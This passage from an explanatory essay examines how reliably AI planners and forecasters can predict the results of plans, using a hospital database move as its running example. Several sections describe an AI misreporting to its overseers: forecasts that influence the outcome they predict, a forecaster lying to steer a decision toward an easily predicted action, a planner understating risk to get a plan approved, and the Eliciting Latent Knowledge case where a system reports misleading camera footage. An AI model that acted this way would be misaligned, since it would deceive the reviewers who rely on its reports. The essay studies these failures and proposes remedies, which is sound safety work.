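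For yes-or-no events, they show that special scores can make this error as small as one likes, provided the forecast's influence is limited. But the designer might then have to pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and only a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and constructs a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation.

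Developers can avoid the problem in training by treating the observed outcomes as fixed while they adjust the forecaster. If the first forecast in the hospital example is zero, failures occur 20 per cent of the time, so the next forecast is 20 per cent. The next two are 30 and 35 per cent, and later forecasts approach the honest figure of 40. LawZero's proposal never to reward a predictor for the effects of its answers relies on much the same idea.

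An honest forecast can still be harmful. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank whose customers withdraw their money if they expect a bank run, so the forecast affects the probability of a run. In their formula, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each match the resulting probability. The training method just described ends at 10 per cent if it starts below 60, and at 90 per cent if it starts above. These two forecasts are equally honest and have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, but the bank's customers are far better off with the 10 per cent forecast.

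### Forecasts that depend on the decision

Reviewers can remove part of this influence by asking what will happen under each possible decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a simplified epidemic. If the forecast chance of many infections is above 50 per cent, the government orders social distancing and few infections follow. Otherwise it does nothing and many follow. Any single forecast is therefore wrong, but two forecasts, one of many infections without distancing and one of few with it, are both right whatever the government does. Climate projections for different emission scenarios have the same form.

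This works reliably only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the decision. In the hospital, clinics may read the report after the reviewer has approved the plan and change their behaviour again. The hospital would have to keep the forecast from them, or ask for a separate forecast for each way they might respond.

Boeken and colleagues also propose scoring forecasts with an unbiased estimate of how far the forecast is from the actual distribution. For a yes-or-no event, one such estimate is

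(p − y₁)(p − y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are two independent outcomes under the same forecast, each 1 or 0. Its average is (p − f(p))², so making the outcome more predictable no longer improves the score. In the hospital example, a forecast of zero now has an expected score of 0.04, worse than the 0 for an honest 40 per cent. Nobody can move the same hospital's records twice under the same conditions, but a simulator with saved states can produce both outcomes.

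### When the forecaster gains from the choice

Conditional forecasts also let a forecaster influence which plan the reviewer chooses. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm illustrated this in 2010, in an example that Hudson repeats. One action succeeds 50 per cent of the time and another 25 per cent. The forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so here higher scores are better. If both forecasts are honest, the decision maker takes the better action and the forecaster expects a score of

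0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.69

If the forecaster says that the better action succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, the decision maker takes the other one. The expected score rises to

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56

because failure is easier to predict there. Othman and Sandholm proved that no score can prevent this if it treats all outcomes alike and the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast.

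That proof concerns one forecaster, and Hudson shows that two competing forecasters can solve the problem. Each receives its own score minus the other's, and the decision maker judges each action by the more favourable forecast. If one forecaster lies about the better action and the other is honest, the decision maker still takes that action, and the liar's expected score is 0.22 below the other's. If both lie, either can gain by telling the truth instead. Neither gains an advantage by steering the decision maker towards a predictable action, because that would raise both scores equally. In toy-environment experiments, this kind of competition also removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

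The basic proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Two language models may share a false belief, and then neither gains by correcting it. The theory also assumes that forecasters care only about their scores. According to *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), earlier research on decision markets usually assumed that experts had no direct interest in the decision.

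An AI planner may have an interest in understating risk if its training rewards completed plans. Suppose the hospital approves plans with a risk of at most 10 per cent, and the planner estimates a risk of 15 per cent. Reporting 10 per cent instead worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.05², or 0.0025, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a small reward for approval would outweigh that penalty. A separate forecaster whose training never rewards approval avoids this particular conflict of interest.

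### Good measurements and bad facts

Even an accurate forecast of a measurement can mislead. Suppose the hospital judges its move by whether the new database contains as many records as the old one. A plan that replaces lost records with blank entries would pass, and a system that predicted the matching count would get a perfect score. Thermometers can also be wrong, but nobody selects the weather to produce a particular reading. A planner that searches for good measurements may select plans that make the measurements wrong.

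The Alignment Research Center, a US non-profit, described a harder version of the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In its example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the footage still appears to show the diamond. The system may have internal information that the diamond is gone, but it is difficult to train it to report this. This is because a system that reports the facts gives the same answers as one that reports what a person would believe from the footage, in every case that people can judge correctly.

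Bengio and colleagues raised a similar concern about their 2024 guardrail, that an agent might bring about an unusual state in which the system records no harm even though harm has occurred. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues looked for facts inside the model by finding a pattern in its activity that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues replied in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that the method can pick up other prominent features of the text instead of what the model knows. Reading a model's internal state is therefore not yet a reliable way to check its reports.

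For many plans, a random audit is good enough. If doctors check 300 randomly chosen records against paper copies and find no faults, the share of faulty records is probably below 1 per cent. The audit works only if the planner does not know in advance which records the doctors will check, and the doctors can recognise a fault.

### Plans with no comparable past

A new kind of plan may have no close precedent. Suppose clinics are moving to new database software that either works the same at any scale or fails with more than 200 clinics. If no past move involved more than 40 clinics, both hypotheses predict every past result equally well. By Bayes' rule, even a thousand successful moves would leave the odds between them unchanged, so the forecast for a move with 300 clinics depends entirely on the prior.

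The correct theory may also be missing from the list. Bengio and colleagues note that, under suitable conditions, the posterior then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth on the kind of data observed. Those theories can still be wrong about situations the data never covered.

The hospital can make the plan less novel by moving one clinic first, then ten, then 50, and comparing each forecast with the result. This works well for problems that grow gradually, but it wouldn't reveal the failure at 200 clinics until the hospital had moved that many. A simulation of the software might reveal the failure sooner, if its designers included the cause.

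Evaluators can also measure how much novelty harms a system's forecasts by withholding a whole category of past plans from training and testing the system on it, much as Van Velthoven and colleagues tested weather models on temperatures beyond any in the training period. If the forecasts become much worse, the reviewer should distrust precise probabilities for unfamiliar plans. The system can still describe possible results under stated assumptions, as climate scientists do with scenarios and storylines.

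### Which plans are most like the weather?

The table ranks five kinds of plan from most to least like weather forecasting. The ranking is the author's inference from the conditions above, and no study has tested it.

| Kind of plan | Past cases | Evidence about options not taken | Effect of the forecast on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine software changes, tried first on a copy | Very many | Replay | Small |
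| Repeated choices, such as delivery routes or stock orders | Very many | Random choice between reasonable options | Usually small |
| One-off projects with familiar steps, such as the hospital's move | Many for the steps, few for the whole | Trials of the technical parts | Moderate, through staff |
| Plans that depend on other people's reactions, such as negotiations or large trades | Some, often in different circumstances | Little | Large |
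| New and irreversible plans, such as releasing an engineered organism | None that are close | None | Hard to know |

The conditions hold best for routine software changes, which engineers can repeat, reverse and measure within minutes. Delivery routes come second. A company soon collects thousands of results, but drivers and customers respond in ways that a saved state can't reproduce. A negotiation ranks below the hospital's move, even if the planner has seen many negotiations, because the other side may learn of the forecast and change its strategy.

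Different consequences of the same plan can belong in different rows. For the hospital's move, the probability that the copying will finish by Saturday night is close to a weather forecast, because engineers can time the process repeatedly on a copy. The probability that staff will refuse to use the new system is much less like a weather forecast, and the probability of a fault nobody has seen before is the least like one.
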